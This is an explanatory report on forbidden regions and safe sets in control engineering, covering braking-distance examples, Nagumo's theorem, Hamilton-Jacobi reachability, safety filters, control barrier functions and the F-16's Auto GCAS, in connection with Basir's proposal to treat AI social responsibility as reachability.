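# Forbidden regions as a way to enforce responsibility in adaptive systems

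## What does it mean to forbid a region?

In control engineering, a forbidden region is a set of conditions that a machine must never enter, such as an aircraft being inside a mountain or two spacecraft being closer together than some fixed distance. Engineers work out beforehand which conditions still allow the machine to avoid the region, and they build in a device that overrides the pilot or the computer when a command would take the machine outside those conditions. In *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025), Otman Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed governing the social effects of AI systems in much the same way, by setting limits on quantities such as unfairness and intervening to keep the system within them. Whether the method also works for institutions depends on what it requires, and the example of a car driving straight at a wall shows most of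 those requirements.

### The car and the wall

The car's distance from the wall and its speed are enough to predict where it will go. Together they make up its *state*, the list of quantities that, with the future inputs, determines how a system will evolve. Distance alone is not enough, because where a car ten metres from the wall goes next depends on whether it is moving at walking pace or motorway speed. Which quantities belong in the list depends on the system and on what one wants to prevent. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on devices that override unsafe commands, uses eight numbers for two aircraft flying in formation at one altitude (a position and a velocity in two directions for each). For a spacecraft manoeuvring near another it uses five, including fuel, because one requirement is that the fuel never runs out.

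On a chart with distance on one axis and speed on the other, a point represents the car at any moment. As the car drives, the point moves and traces a line called a *trajectory*.

The driver influences the trajectory through the *control input*, here the pedals. The theory is needed because this input has limits, so the car cannot stop instantly. The trajectory also depends on *disturbances*, which the driver does not choose, such as ice on the road, a tailwind or a downhill slope. A guarantee that the car will never hit the wall is only as reliable as the prior estimate of how slippery the road can get. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point about models in general, noting that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold where the real system departs significantly from it.

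The *forbidden region* consists of every state in which the car has hit the wall or gone through it, at any speed. All other states form the *allowed set*. This set can be defined by one inequality that depends on distance but not speed. The rule for the two aircraft is also a single inequality, requiring the distance between them to be at least 30 metres. When there are several such requirements, the allowed set contains the states that meet all of them.

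### Allowed is not the same as safe

In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, the car is two feet from the wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. It has not touched anything, so by the definition just given it is in the allowed set. But it will reach the wall in about fourteen thousandths of a second, and no brakes can stop it in that distance. The tutorial calls such conditions "inevitable collision states". The formation aircraft can be in one too. The second aircraft may be slightly more than 30 metres from the first, as the rule requires, but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend out of the way.

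De Doná and Lévine (2013) make the same point in *On Barriers in State and Input Constrained Nonlinear Systems* with a particle that must stay on one side of a surface while a force of limited strength pushes it. Only an infinite force could reverse the particle at the last instant, so it needs a buffer in front of the surface. The buffer's thickness depends on the particle's position and velocity, so a fixed margin large enough for every case would waste room in some. In the limiting case, the particle is moving exactly along the surface when it arrives. For the car, which can move in only one direction, this means stopping with its bumper against the wall.

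So the definition of safety has to cover the system's future states. A condition is *invariant* if, once true, it stays true on every trajectory the system can follow. With a reckless driver, "the car has not hit the wall" is not invariant, because it can become false later. "The car can still stop before the wall" is invariant if something always brakes in time. A set S of states is invariant when x(t₀) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for every later time t, where x is the state. A *safe set* is a part of the allowed set in which some available control can keep the system forever. The union of all safe sets is the *largest safe set*. Its edge separates the states from which a collision can still be avoided from those where it can't, and for the car, a short braking calculation finds this edge.

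Two details of this definition matter a good deal later on.

De Doná and Lévine stress that the constraints must hold forever, not just over a finite window, and they show that lengthening the window can only remove states from the set that passes. A check covering only the next second would approve a car heading toward a wall 290 feet away at 100 miles an hour, because the impact is two seconds away. But the car could not stop in time, since ordinary brakes need more than 290 feet at that speed.

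It also includes the phrase "some available control". Hobbs and colleagues note that the existence, size and shape of an invariant set all depend on the controller. A controller that brakes hard can keep the car safe in more states than one that brakes gently. The largest safe set includes every state from which some permitted way of driving would keep the car safe, so it depends on the car, the road and the wall rather than on a particular controller.

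The *reachable set* contains all the states the system can get to from its starting state, and is easy to confuse with a safe set. Suppose a car is half a mile from a wall, moving at moderate speed, and the driver is free to do anything. The car is in the largest safe set because some ways of driving avoid the wall, but the wall is in the reachable set because other ways of driving hit it. If an override cancels every command that would take the car out of the safe set, no trajectory ends at the wall, and the reachable set no longer overlaps the forbidden region. A claim that a bad state is "unreachable" is therefore about the system with its overrides in place, and depends on what those overrides are and whether they always work.

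Suppose finally that the car's software retunes itself every month using data from its trips. That makes it an *adaptive system*, one whose behaviour changes with experience. A proof that March's controller keeps the car off the wall may not hold for April's. The largest safe set would stay the same after retuning, because it doesn't depend on the controller, but worn brakes would change it. *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability* (Basir, 2026) uses "adaptation" broadly to include learning, policy updates, the automation of procedures, and feedback through the system's surroundings. In that sense, an organisation that rewrites its own rules is adaptive even if its software never changes.

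### The parked car

A forbidden region only rules out something bad. If the requirement is that a car must not hit a wall, the car can satisfy it indefinitely by staying parked fifty feet away with its brake on. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a safety property, in contrast to a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens, such as the car arriving somewhere. De Doná and Lévine state explicitly that their problem has no quantity to maximise and no "target to reach".

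Engineers make use of this. Since a vehicle at rest stays at rest, Hobbs and colleagues recommend safe stopping places as a fallback for ground vehicles and for aircraft that can land vertically. An ordinary aeroplane would crash if it stopped in the air, so its fallback is a circle it can fly repeatedly, and a spacecraft's is a safe orbit. A fallback only keeps the system safe, so useful behaviour has to come from elsewhere, usually from a main controller whose commands the override changes as little as possible.

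Forbidden regions can express some positive goals if the state includes a clock. "The car must be in the garage by six" forbids every state in which it is past six and the car is not in the garage, so a car that stays parked elsewhere now fails. However, the new requirement may leave no safe states at all, for instance if the garage is behind the wall. Requiring action matters for any system where inaction does harm. A hospital triage system would not be responsible if it avoided unfair rankings by never ranking a patient.

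### Where the idea comes from

In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published the first exact condition for a set to be invariant under a differential equation. The set can be described by a function h that is zero on its boundary and positive inside. In the form used in control engineering, Nagumo's theorem is that, under mild smoothness conditions, the set is invariant exactly when the system's motion does not decrease h at any point where h = 0. A trajectory at the boundary may run along it or turn inwards, but may not point outwards. The theorem is useful because it reduces a question about the system's infinite future to a check on the boundary at a single instant.

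According to *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control* (Blanchini and Miani, 2008), control engineers began working with sets of this kind in the early 1970s, through research on a special class of dynamic games. They largely dropped the approach because the computers of the time could not carry out the calculations, and returned to it when better computers arrived. The literature was large by the end of the century, and the survey *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999) lists 178 references.

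The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin had meanwhile started viability theory in 1976. It is the study of which starting points allow a system to respect its constraints indefinitely, and the largest safe set is called the "viability kernel". Aubin had biology and economics in mind as well as engineering, so the idea that a social system might have a region it must stay inside did not originate with AI. Viability theory still requires a description of how the system can evolve, which is easy to write for a car but has long been disputed for an economy.

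A separate line of work deals with systems that have no speeds or distances. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* defines a discrete-event system as one that evolves through abrupt events at irregular and possibly unknown intervals, such as a job arriving or a machine starting or breaking down. Ramadge and Wonham, who wrote the paper, developed a theory of supervisors for such systems from the early 1980s. A supervisor can block some events but not others, which are called *uncontrollable events*, and it cannot force any event to occur. In a factory, it might be able to keep a machine from starting but not to keep a running machine from failing. As with the position two feet from the wall, the supervisor has to keep the factory out of a state where nothing is wrong if a failure there would lead straight to a forbidden state.

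*Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, by Ramadge and Wonham, starts from the "legal language", the collection of event sequences that the designer is willing to permit. It reduces the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable part of that language. This corresponds to finding the largest safe set inside the allowed set, with sequences of events in place of positions and speeds. Offices and agencies look more like factories than cars, since their histories consist of applications, decisions and appeals, and Basir's second paper takes up the discrete branch.

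### Two meanings of "admissible"

Papers in this literature use "admissible" in different ways, so readers should check its meaning each time. De Doná and Lévine use "admissible set" and "admissible region" for the set of states from which the constraints can be met for all time, which is the largest safe set. Basir uses "admissible region" for the states that meet the constraints now, which is the allowed set, and in the 2025 paper he adds "safe" in brackets as a synonym. The car two feet from the wall is in Basir's admissible region but not in De Doná and Lévine's. Hobbs and colleagues apply "admissible" to control inputs, and mean only that the brakes or motors can deliver them.

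From here on, *allowed set* means the states outside the forbidden region, and *largest safe set* means the states from which the system can be kept in the allowed set. This report uses "admissible" only where an author's own wording matters.

| Term | Hobbs and colleagues | De Doná and Lévine | Basir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden region | collision states (for the car) | forbidden region | inadmissible states, forbidden markings |
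| Allowed set | constraint set, allowable set | constraint set | admissible region |
| Largest safe set | viability kernel | admissible set | no separate term |

The gap in the last column matters because theorems about invariance apply to safe sets, and an allowed set is usually too big for them. It includes states from which the system can no longer avoid the forbidden region. A safeguard that waits until the system leaves the allowed set acts only after the car has hit the wall.

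### The proposal

Basir holds that a system is responsible if and only if it cannot reach any forbidden configuration as it runs, however much it learns and whatever it would gain by entering one. He wants to exclude, for example, an agency whose staff can no longer in practice overrule a risk score, and a content platform that has outgrown its human oversight. He makes invariance a hard requirement in the 2026 version, having disclaimed any formal guarantee of it in the 2025 version.

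To forbid a region for a benefits office, somebody has to say which numbers make up the office's state and how they change, then identify what can keep the office out of the region, as a brake does for a car, and how strongly it acts. It is also unclear how much of responsibility a forbidden region can express, since an office that decides nothing would stay out of many such regions, just as a parked car does. All of this also has to remain valid as the system and the people around it change.

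## Which states can be kept safe forever?

The question is easiest for a system that nobody steers. Its state x changes by a fixed rule, dx/dt = f(x), so each starting state has only one future, and one can find out whether that future is safe by running the rule forward. What one records on the way is a *safety margin* c(x), a number that is zero or positive in the allowed set and negative in the forbidden region. For the car it is the distance from the wall. The *value* of a state is the smallest margin that ever occurs on the trajectory starting there:

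V(x) = min c(x(τ)) over all τ ≥ 0

The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest invariant set inside the allowed set, as Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026) prove in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*. If the margin never goes negative from x onwards, it never goes negative from any later point on the same trajectory, so the trajectory stays in the set. Any invariant set of allowed states contains only states whose margin stays non-negative, so it lies inside this one.

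The method has been applied to robot arms that imitate a human demonstration, where a learned policy assigns a velocity to every position. Nobody can simulate an infinite future, so the method assumes that the arm settles at one resting point away from all obstacles, and that the time it takes to come within some small distance of that point can be calculated. After that time the margin stays positive and the simulation can stop. If the arm approaches its target exponentially, this time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance. In the simplest case, with a convergence rate of one per second, an arm one metre away comes within a centimetre in about nine seconds.

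With a driver, each starting state has many possible futures, and only one of them needs to be safe. Engineers call a safe set *controlled invariant* because it takes a suitable control to keep the trajectory inside. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a doctoral dissertation on robots that avoid obstacles, Derajić (2026) defines the term for systems that move in steps. From every state in the set, at least one input must lead to a next state in the set, where the controller can choose again. Vats and colleagues compute the safe set for a single policy. It is usually smaller than the largest safe set, which also includes states that a different policy could keep safe.

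### Nagumo's condition

Simulation checks one state at a time, and a set normally contains infinitely many, so Nagumo's boundary check saves a great deal of work. With h positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside, the condition for a system without control is

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Where this rate is negative on the boundary, the motion points outward and the state leaves. Trajectories have no jumps, so the state can leave only by passing through h = 0, and if the rate is never negative on the boundary, h is not falling there.

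The argument also needs two smoothness assumptions. The first is that the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. If the state is a single number x that moves left at constant speed, dx/dt = −1, it leaves the set x ≥ 0. But if we describe this set with h(x) = x³, the rate of change of h is −3x², which is zero at x = 0, so the set passes the test. The second assumption is usually that f is Lipschitz, which means that its value changes at most in proportion to the change in x. Each starting state then has exactly one trajectory. Without this assumption, a set can pass the test even though some trajectories leave it. If dx/dt = −√|x|, the rate of change is zero at x = 0, so a state that starts there can stay there, but it can also follow x = −t²/4 and leave the set immediately.

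When the system has a control input u, the condition becomes that every boundary point x has some permitted u for which ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ 0. These inputs must also form a control law regular enough for the trajectories to exist.

The car's allowed set fails this test. Its boundary is the wall, at distance d = 0, so the obvious choice is h = d. The rate of change of h is then −v, where v is the speed towards the wall. The brakes do not appear in this expression because they change the speed first and the distance only later. Any car that reaches the wall still moving therefore violates the condition, whatever the driver does. To pass, a set must take speed into account.

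### The braking distance

Let b be the strongest braking the car can manage. From speed v, full braking takes v/b seconds, and the average speed during that time is v/2, so the car covers v²/(2b) before it stops. The largest safe set for a car heading towards the wall is therefore

d ≥ v²/(2b)

A car that is standing still or reversing away needs only d ≥ 0. Hobbs and colleagues and Derajić both arrive at this parabola.

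With b = 5 m/s², roughly half the acceleration of gravity, a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 m/s it needs 90 metres, so a 50% increase in speed more than doubles the stopping distance. The formula also gives the highest safe speed at a distance d from the wall, √(2bd), which is 10 m/s at ten metres.

These figures assume that the brakes act at once. If they act a second late and the car keeps its speed until then, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers another 20 metres and needs 60 in all. At 30 m/s it needs 120. At 45 metres and 20 m/s, a car will stop in time if its brakes are already on, but not if its driver has yet to react. Distance and speed are the same in both cases, so the state must also include the delay.

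Without the delay, one can check the parabola against Nagumo's condition. Take h = d − v²/(2b) and let a be the braking that the driver actually applies, at most b. Then

dh/dt = −v + va/b = −v(1 − a/b)

For a moving car this is negative unless a = b, so only full braking keeps a car on the boundary in the set. Anywhere inside the boundary, the driver can use any input for the moment. This is the largest possible safe set, because a car outside it would hit the wall even under full braking. A driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² also has a safe set, but at 20 m/s it starts 80 metres from the wall instead of 40.

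### The two parts of the boundary

In the car's chart of distance and speed, the edge of the largest safe set has two parts. One lies along the wall, at d = 0, where the car is touching the wall and either standing still or backing away. The other is the braking curve, which runs through the allowed states some distance in front of the wall. The two parts meet at the state where the car has stopped with its bumper against the wall.

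De Doná and Lévine prove that the boundary has this form for a wide class of systems. They call the piece on the constraint the *usable part* and the piece inside the allowed states the *barrier*, terms from Rufus Isaacs's work on differential games. A trajectory can cross the barrier outwards, but it cannot get back in without first breaking a constraint. If some control could bring the state back into the safe set without breaking a constraint, the state would already have been in the safe set.

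They also show how to compute the barrier, by working backwards in time:

1. Find the points on the constraint where the best available control makes the motion exactly tangent to it. For the car, this is the point where v = 0.
2. At such a point, draw an arrow λ perpendicular to the constraint and pointing out of the allowed set.
3. Follow the system backwards from there. At each instant use the control u that makes λ · f(x, u) as small as possible, and let λ turn according to a differential equation of its own. Along the barrier this smallest value is zero, which means that even the best control cannot move the state inwards and can at most keep it on the edge.

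For the car, the procedure gives full braking throughout. At t seconds before the car stops, its speed is bt and its distance from the stopping point is bt²/2, and eliminating t gives d = v²/(2b) again. The procedure is more useful where nobody knows the answer beforehand. One of their examples is a mass on a spring that must not move past a fixed position, with a limited force available to hold it back. Replacing the ordinary spring with one that stiffens as it stretches shrinks the safe set considerably, because the stiffer spring stores more energy and can throw the mass past the limit. The forbidden region and the available force are the same in both cases, so those two things alone do not determine the safe set.

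The conditions are necessary, so every barrier satisfies them, but they may also produce curves that are not part of the boundary. These curves have to be found and discarded.

### Bounded disturbances

So far, only the driver has influenced the car. *On the Boundary of the Robust Admissible Set* (Rußwurm, Lévine and Streif, 2025) extends the theory to systems with disturbances that can take any value within known limits. A state now counts as safe only if a single control meets all constraints under every disturbance within those limits. The boundary again has a usable part and a barrier. Along the barrier, the best control and the worst disturbance form a saddle point, meaning that changing the control alone cannot help the system meet the constraints, and changing the disturbance alone cannot make them harder to meet.

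Their example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind another. The state consists of the leader's speed, the follower's speed and the gap between them. The gap must be at least the distance the follower covers in 1.8 seconds and at most 100 metres. The follower weighs 1,650 kg and can brake or accelerate at up to 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. The leader's speed may change by up to 0.3 m/s every second in either direction, and a second disturbance of up to 0.4 g acts on the follower.

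In the worst case, this second disturbance cancels four-fifths of the braking and leaves 0.1 g. Ignoring air resistance, a car approaching a wall at 20 m/s would then need about 204 metres to stop instead of 41. Guaranteeing safety against every disturbance within the limits can therefore require much more stopping distance, and how much more depends largely on who sets the limits and how.

The computed safe region shrinks as the leader's speed rises, partly because the constraints allow a narrower range of distances. At 10 m/s a follower must stay between 18 and 100 metres back, a range of 82 metres. At 45 m/s the minimum rises to 81 metres, which leaves a range of 19 metres.

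Rußwurm and colleagues define a control as a function of time alone, so the follower's commands are fixed before any disturbance occurs. If this definition is taken literally, no control would keep the follower safe in their own example. Suppose the follower runs through the same commands in two cases, one where the leader gains 0.3 m/s every second and one where it loses 0.3 m/s every second. After t seconds the two gaps differ by 0.3t² metres. By the nineteenth second the difference is over 100 metres, so the follower has broken a rule in at least one case. The region they compute makes more sense as the safe set of a follower that keeps watching the gap and responds to it. They mention a version in which the controller measures each disturbance as it happens, but they do not pursue it.

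Disturbances also affect allowed states outside the safe set. Such a state leads to a violation under the worst disturbances, whereas without disturbances it does so whatever the driver does. Rußwurm and colleagues note that the system might still get back into the set under milder disturbances, though nobody can guarantee it.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The most general method for finding these sets is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Derajić sets out in detail. It uses the same idea as the simulation at the start of this section, the smallest margin on the way, but now somebody has to choose a control and the disturbance may be as bad as possible. The value of a state becomes the smallest future margin under the best control and the worst disturbance:

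V(x) = min over disturbances, max over controls, of the smallest c(x(τ))

In Derajić's version, the disturbance may depend on the controller's current action but not on its later ones. Ice and wind cannot respond to the controller in this way, so the assumption is cautious. A state that is safe against a disturbance that can depend on the current action is also safe against one that cannot.

A state is safe exactly when V ≥ 0. The edge of the safe set is normally the *zero level set*, where V = 0 and the best possible outcome is to touch the constraint without breaking it. De Doná and Lévine describe their boundary by the same equation with the sign reversed. Rußwurm and colleagues add that this description needs at least one state whose value is exactly zero, an assumption the earlier paper omitted.

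Computers find V by starting with a horizon of zero and lengthening it. They cover the state space with a grid and store a value at every grid point. With no time to go, nothing can happen, so the first value is just the present margin, c(x). For a horizon longer by a small time Δt, the computer works out at each point how fast the stored value would change under the best control and the worst disturbance w:

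H = max over u, min over w, of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, w)

The algorithm adds Δt × H to the stored value and caps the result at c(x), since the smallest margin on a trajectory cannot exceed the margin at its start. It repeats this step until the values stop changing.

We can do this by hand for the car. Both cars in the table travel at 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s². One starts 30 metres from the wall and the other starts 50 metres away.

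| Horizon | Value at 30 m | Value at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 50 m |
| 1 s | 12.5 m | 32.5 m |
| 2 s | 0 m | 20 m |
| 3 s | −7.5 m | 12.5 m |
| 4 s | −10 m | 10 m |
| 5 s | −10 m | 10 m |

With a horizon of one or two seconds, the nearer car still counts as safe. The values stop changing after four seconds, when both cars would have come to rest. The nearer car then has a value of −10 metres, the distance by which it would overshoot if the wall were not solid. The final value is the present distance minus the braking distance, d − v²/(2b), which is the function h from the boundary check. The method therefore shows both whether a state is safe and by what margin, and the gradient of V shows which way to steer to increase that margin. Engineers use such functions as candidates for the barrier functions that keep a running system inside its safe set.

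### What the calculation costs

The main limitation is the size of the grid. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two quantities need 10,000 cells, three quantities need a million (10⁶), and six need a trillion (10¹²). At eight bytes per value, a million cells take eight megabytes and a trillion take eight terabytes, and the computer has to go through every cell at each time step. Derajić puts the practical limit at about five or six state variables, and for six the grid has to be much coarser than 100 points per dimension.

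A good choice of variables can reduce the number of cells needed. Describing the two aircraft in formation with eight numbers would require 10¹⁶ cells. If only their relative position and velocity matter, four numbers and 10⁸ cells are enough, and the collision region becomes a fixed disc around the origin. But not every problem can be simplified this way. The solution also holds only for the obstacles included in the calculation, so a robot exploring an unknown building would in principle have to redo the calculation each time it saw a new one.

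Rußwurm and colleagues avoid the grid by tracing the boundary with ordinary differential equations, solved backwards from the points of tangency. This gives the exact boundary for a whole range of leader speeds at once. Their worked example has only three state variables, though, so it doesn't show how well the method works on problems with too many variables for a grid.

Many engineers settle for a safe set smaller than the largest one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass on a damped spring, whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. They use a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy that only decreases as the system moves. Once the energy is below a given level, it stays below it, so all the states under that level form an invariant set. In the example, this set is an ellipse covering about 69% of the allowed square. This method avoids solving for the largest invariant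 set, but a controller confined to the ellipse would treat some safe states as unsafe.

The newer alternative is to train a neural network to approximate V. The long calculation happens once, before the robot is switched on, and afterwards the network can supply a value and a gradient for a scene the robot has only just observed. Derajić develops five methods of this kind. Four of them learn from solutions computed on a grid, so they have the same limit on the number of variables. The fifth uses no grid and handles systems with up to 13 state variables, for which a grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10²⁶ cells. In many machines the best command at any moment is an extreme one, such as full braking for the car, so this method tries out sequences of extreme commands to a limited depth. The network is then trained on the resulting safety values, with a penalty for violating the Hamilton-Jacobi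 equation.

The network's values no longer come with a proof of safety. A small error near the zero level set can turn a negative value into a positive one, so that the network labels an unsafe state as safe. Low error on test states doesn't rule this out, because the error may be larger at states between them or in scenes unlike the training data.

Derajić recovers part of the guarantee by training the network to predict only part of V. V can never be larger than the present margin c, so V = c − r, where r is zero or positive, and the network predicts only r. For the car, r is the braking distance. However wrong the prediction is, a state inside an observed obstacle never counts as safe, because its margin is already negative and subtracting r cannot raise it. States just in front of the obstacle don't have this protection. If the network predicted a braking distance of 35 metres at 20 m/s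 when the true distance was 40 metres, a car 37 metres from the wall would count as safe but would hit the wall at about 5 m/s under full braking.

In simulations and in tests with real ground and flying robots, Derajić's methods avoided collisions better than purely geometric or hand-designed ones, most clearly with moving obstacles and short planning horizons. This is good evidence that the approximation is useful in scenes like those tested. But the tests don't cover every state in a set, as a theorem would, and that matters for a claim that some region is unreachable. Vats and colleagues also use learned approximations for their more complicated policies, although the value they approximate is easier to obtain because there is no control to optimise over.

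### When the largest safe set is empty

Sometimes no state is safe. Under De Doná and Lévine's definition, this means that from every allowed state, every permitted control breaks a constraint within a finite time. They set this case aside as trivial.

Even a simple system may have no state that can be kept safe forever. Suppose a car must not hit a wall but must always drive towards it at 10 m/s or more. Each rule is easy to obey by itself, but a car that starts 200 metres away can obey both for at most 20 seconds. A better driver or a quicker override cannot extend that time.

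The cruise-control example comes close to the same problem. If the leader could accelerate indefinitely, air resistance would eventually stop the follower from keeping up, and the gap would exceed 100 metres from any starting point. Rußwurm and colleagues therefore assume a top speed for the leader, which works out to about 58 m/s with their numbers. Even that seems slightly too high, because a follower keeping pace at more than 56 m/s needs a gap of over 100 metres to satisfy the 1.8-second rule, so no gap meets both constraints.

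A set can also become empty because the disturbances are stronger than the control. If the wind can push a car towards the wall harder than its engine and brakes can resist, no distance is safe, even for a parked car. The same can happen in an office that must never have more than 500 files waiting. If 60 new files arrive every day and the staff can deal with 40, the backlog grows by 20 a day, so even an office that starts with none exceeds the limit on the 26th working day. Monitoring the backlog more closely would not prevent this. The office needs more staff, fewer new files or a different limit.

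A calculation over a finite time can show that the set is empty. If no state can stay safe for ten minutes, none can stay safe forever. But a state that can stay safe for a finite time cannot always stay safe forever, as the car 30 metres from the wall shows. Failing to find a safe set also does not prove that none exists, because methods that look for a convenient smaller set, such as an ellipse, may miss it.

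## How is the boundary enforced while a system runs?

The override, which engineers call a *safety filter*, keeps a car in the safe states. It sits between the machine and the main controller, which may be a person, an ordinary program or a neural network. It receives the current state and the main controller's latest command, then passes on the command closest to that one that keeps the state in the safe set. Aerospace engineers call this method *run-time assurance*, and automatic emergency braking in cars is one version of it.

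### Why nobody has to verify the main controller

In commercial aviation, engineers have to show that an aircraft stays safe under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so test flights alone cannot show this, and a neural network is usually too complicated for a mathematical proof. A safety filter avoids the problem because engineers can justify it with a short argument about a single time step.

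Suppose the car is in a safe set that is invariant under full braking, meaning that full braking would keep the car in the set. The filter calculates where the main controller's command would take the car in the next tenth of a second. If the car would still be in the set, the filter lets the command through. If not, it applies full braking instead. Either way, the car is still in the set after that step, so the same argument applies to the next one. The argument holds however the main controller chooses its commands.

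At the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory described by Hobbs and colleagues, people anywhere can submit code through a website to drive a swarm of small robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. Checking every submission for possible collisions would take the staff far too long, so a filter adjusts the robots' commands as the code runs.

Engineers then mainly have to verify the filter, including its model of the machine, its sensors, the safe set and the backup manoeuvre. These are usually simpler than the main controller because they have no performance goals, and engineers don't have to verify them again each time somebody changes the main controller. But the filter adds parts that can fail. Even if a good filter prevents crashes, a car with a bad main controller may never reach its destination. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using a filter where a simple controller would do the job, and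 they still want some confidence in the main controller.

### Switching to a backup

The simplest filter is a switch between two controllers. In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor tracks the state and the main controller's commands, a backup controller keeps a safe command ready, and decision logic selects which command reaches the machine.

The car from the earlier examples needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If the filter checks ten times a second, the car covers two metres between checks. When the car is 42 metres from the wall, it will be 40 metres away at the next check, which is just enough room to stop, so the filter allows the driver's command. At 40 metres, the car would be only 38 metres away at the next check, so the filter applies the brakes fully and the car stops at the wall four seconds later. A real design would include a buffer and brake somewhat sooner.

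This filter needs a formula for the safe set. Without one, it can simulate the backup manoeuvre instead. Each time, it checks whether the car, after one more step under the driver's command, could still brake to a standstill in front of the wall. This takes one simulated trajectory rather than a map of all safe states, so it suits systems with too many variables for a grid. A new obstacle only changes the input to the simulation. However, longer manoeuvres are harder to predict accurately, and the filter counts a state as safe only if its own backup manoeuvre works from there.

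### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16 fighters in autumn 2014, is a simulating switch with the pilot as the main controller. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffer, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is going to clear the ground.

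In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average speed, the aircraft would have fallen 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds. The recovery did not depend on the main controller, which had failed completely when the pilot lost consciousness.

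The system deliberately acts late. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left before a recovery would just scrape the ground, and settled on 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that begins with less time than that does not disturb an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up. One pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, so they might also turn off a filter that acted earlier to gain some margin.

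The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a part it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The protection holds only when none of these exceptions applies, so "the aircraft does not hit the ground" is not an invariant of an F-16 with Auto GCAS.

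### Barrier functions

A switch either leaves the main controller's command alone or replaces it with the backup, which for a car means braking as hard as possible. If the filter returns control as soon as the state is safe again, the main controller may head straight back to the boundary, and control can alternate rapidly between the two. This wears out brakes and motors and is unpleasant for passengers. Auto GCAS avoids it by continuing the recovery until the aircraft is clear. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that filters based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability are especially prone to rapid switching because the safest command at any moment tends to be extreme. They propose finding all the commands that preserve safety in the current state and choosing one close to the main controller's.

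*Control barrier functions* make the intervention gradual. They build on Nagumo's condition that h must not decrease on the boundary of the safe set. A filter cannot use that condition directly, because the boundary has no thickness and a computer that checks ten times a second would usually miss it. So engineers use a condition that applies throughout the safe set and becomes stricter near the edge:

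dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant. Far inside the set, h is large and can fall quickly. Near the boundary it can fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it cannot fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition again. A trajectory that always satisfies the inequality has h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h never becomes negative. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition, in which any increasing function of h that is zero at zero can replace γh. The function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the set, some command satisfies the inequality.

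At each step the filter then solves a small optimisation problem. With u_des for the main controller's command and u for the one that reaches the machine, it is

minimise |u − u_des|² over all permitted u, subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

For many machines dh/dt depends linearly on u. The problem is then a quadratic program, a type that computers solve quickly and reliably.

For the car, h is the distance left over after braking, d − v²/(2b). If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/b, and for a moving car the inequality becomes

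u ≤ −b(1 − γh/v)

Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second. Its braking distance is 40 metres, so h = 20 metres and γh/v = 0.5. The acceleration may not exceed −2.5 m/s², so the car must brake with at least half strength. If the driver wants to hold the speed, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s², the smallest change that satisfies the condition. If the driver is already braking at 4 m/s², the filter does nothing.

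The table gives the highest permitted acceleration at 20 m/s for two values of γ. Negative numbers mean braking.

| Distance | h | γ = 0.5 per second | γ = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 m/s² | +25 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | +15 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | +5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −3.75 m/s² | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

At 40 metres both filters require full braking. If the driver holds a steady speed, braking starts at 80 metres with the smaller γ and at 50 metres with the larger one. As γ grows, the filter behaves more like the switch. A small γ gives a smoother ride and leaves time to correct errors in the model, but it also overrides many commands that would have been harmless.

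The filter never requires more than the brakes can deliver, because the definition of h already includes their strength. Full braking makes dh/dt zero, which satisfies the condition anywhere in the set.

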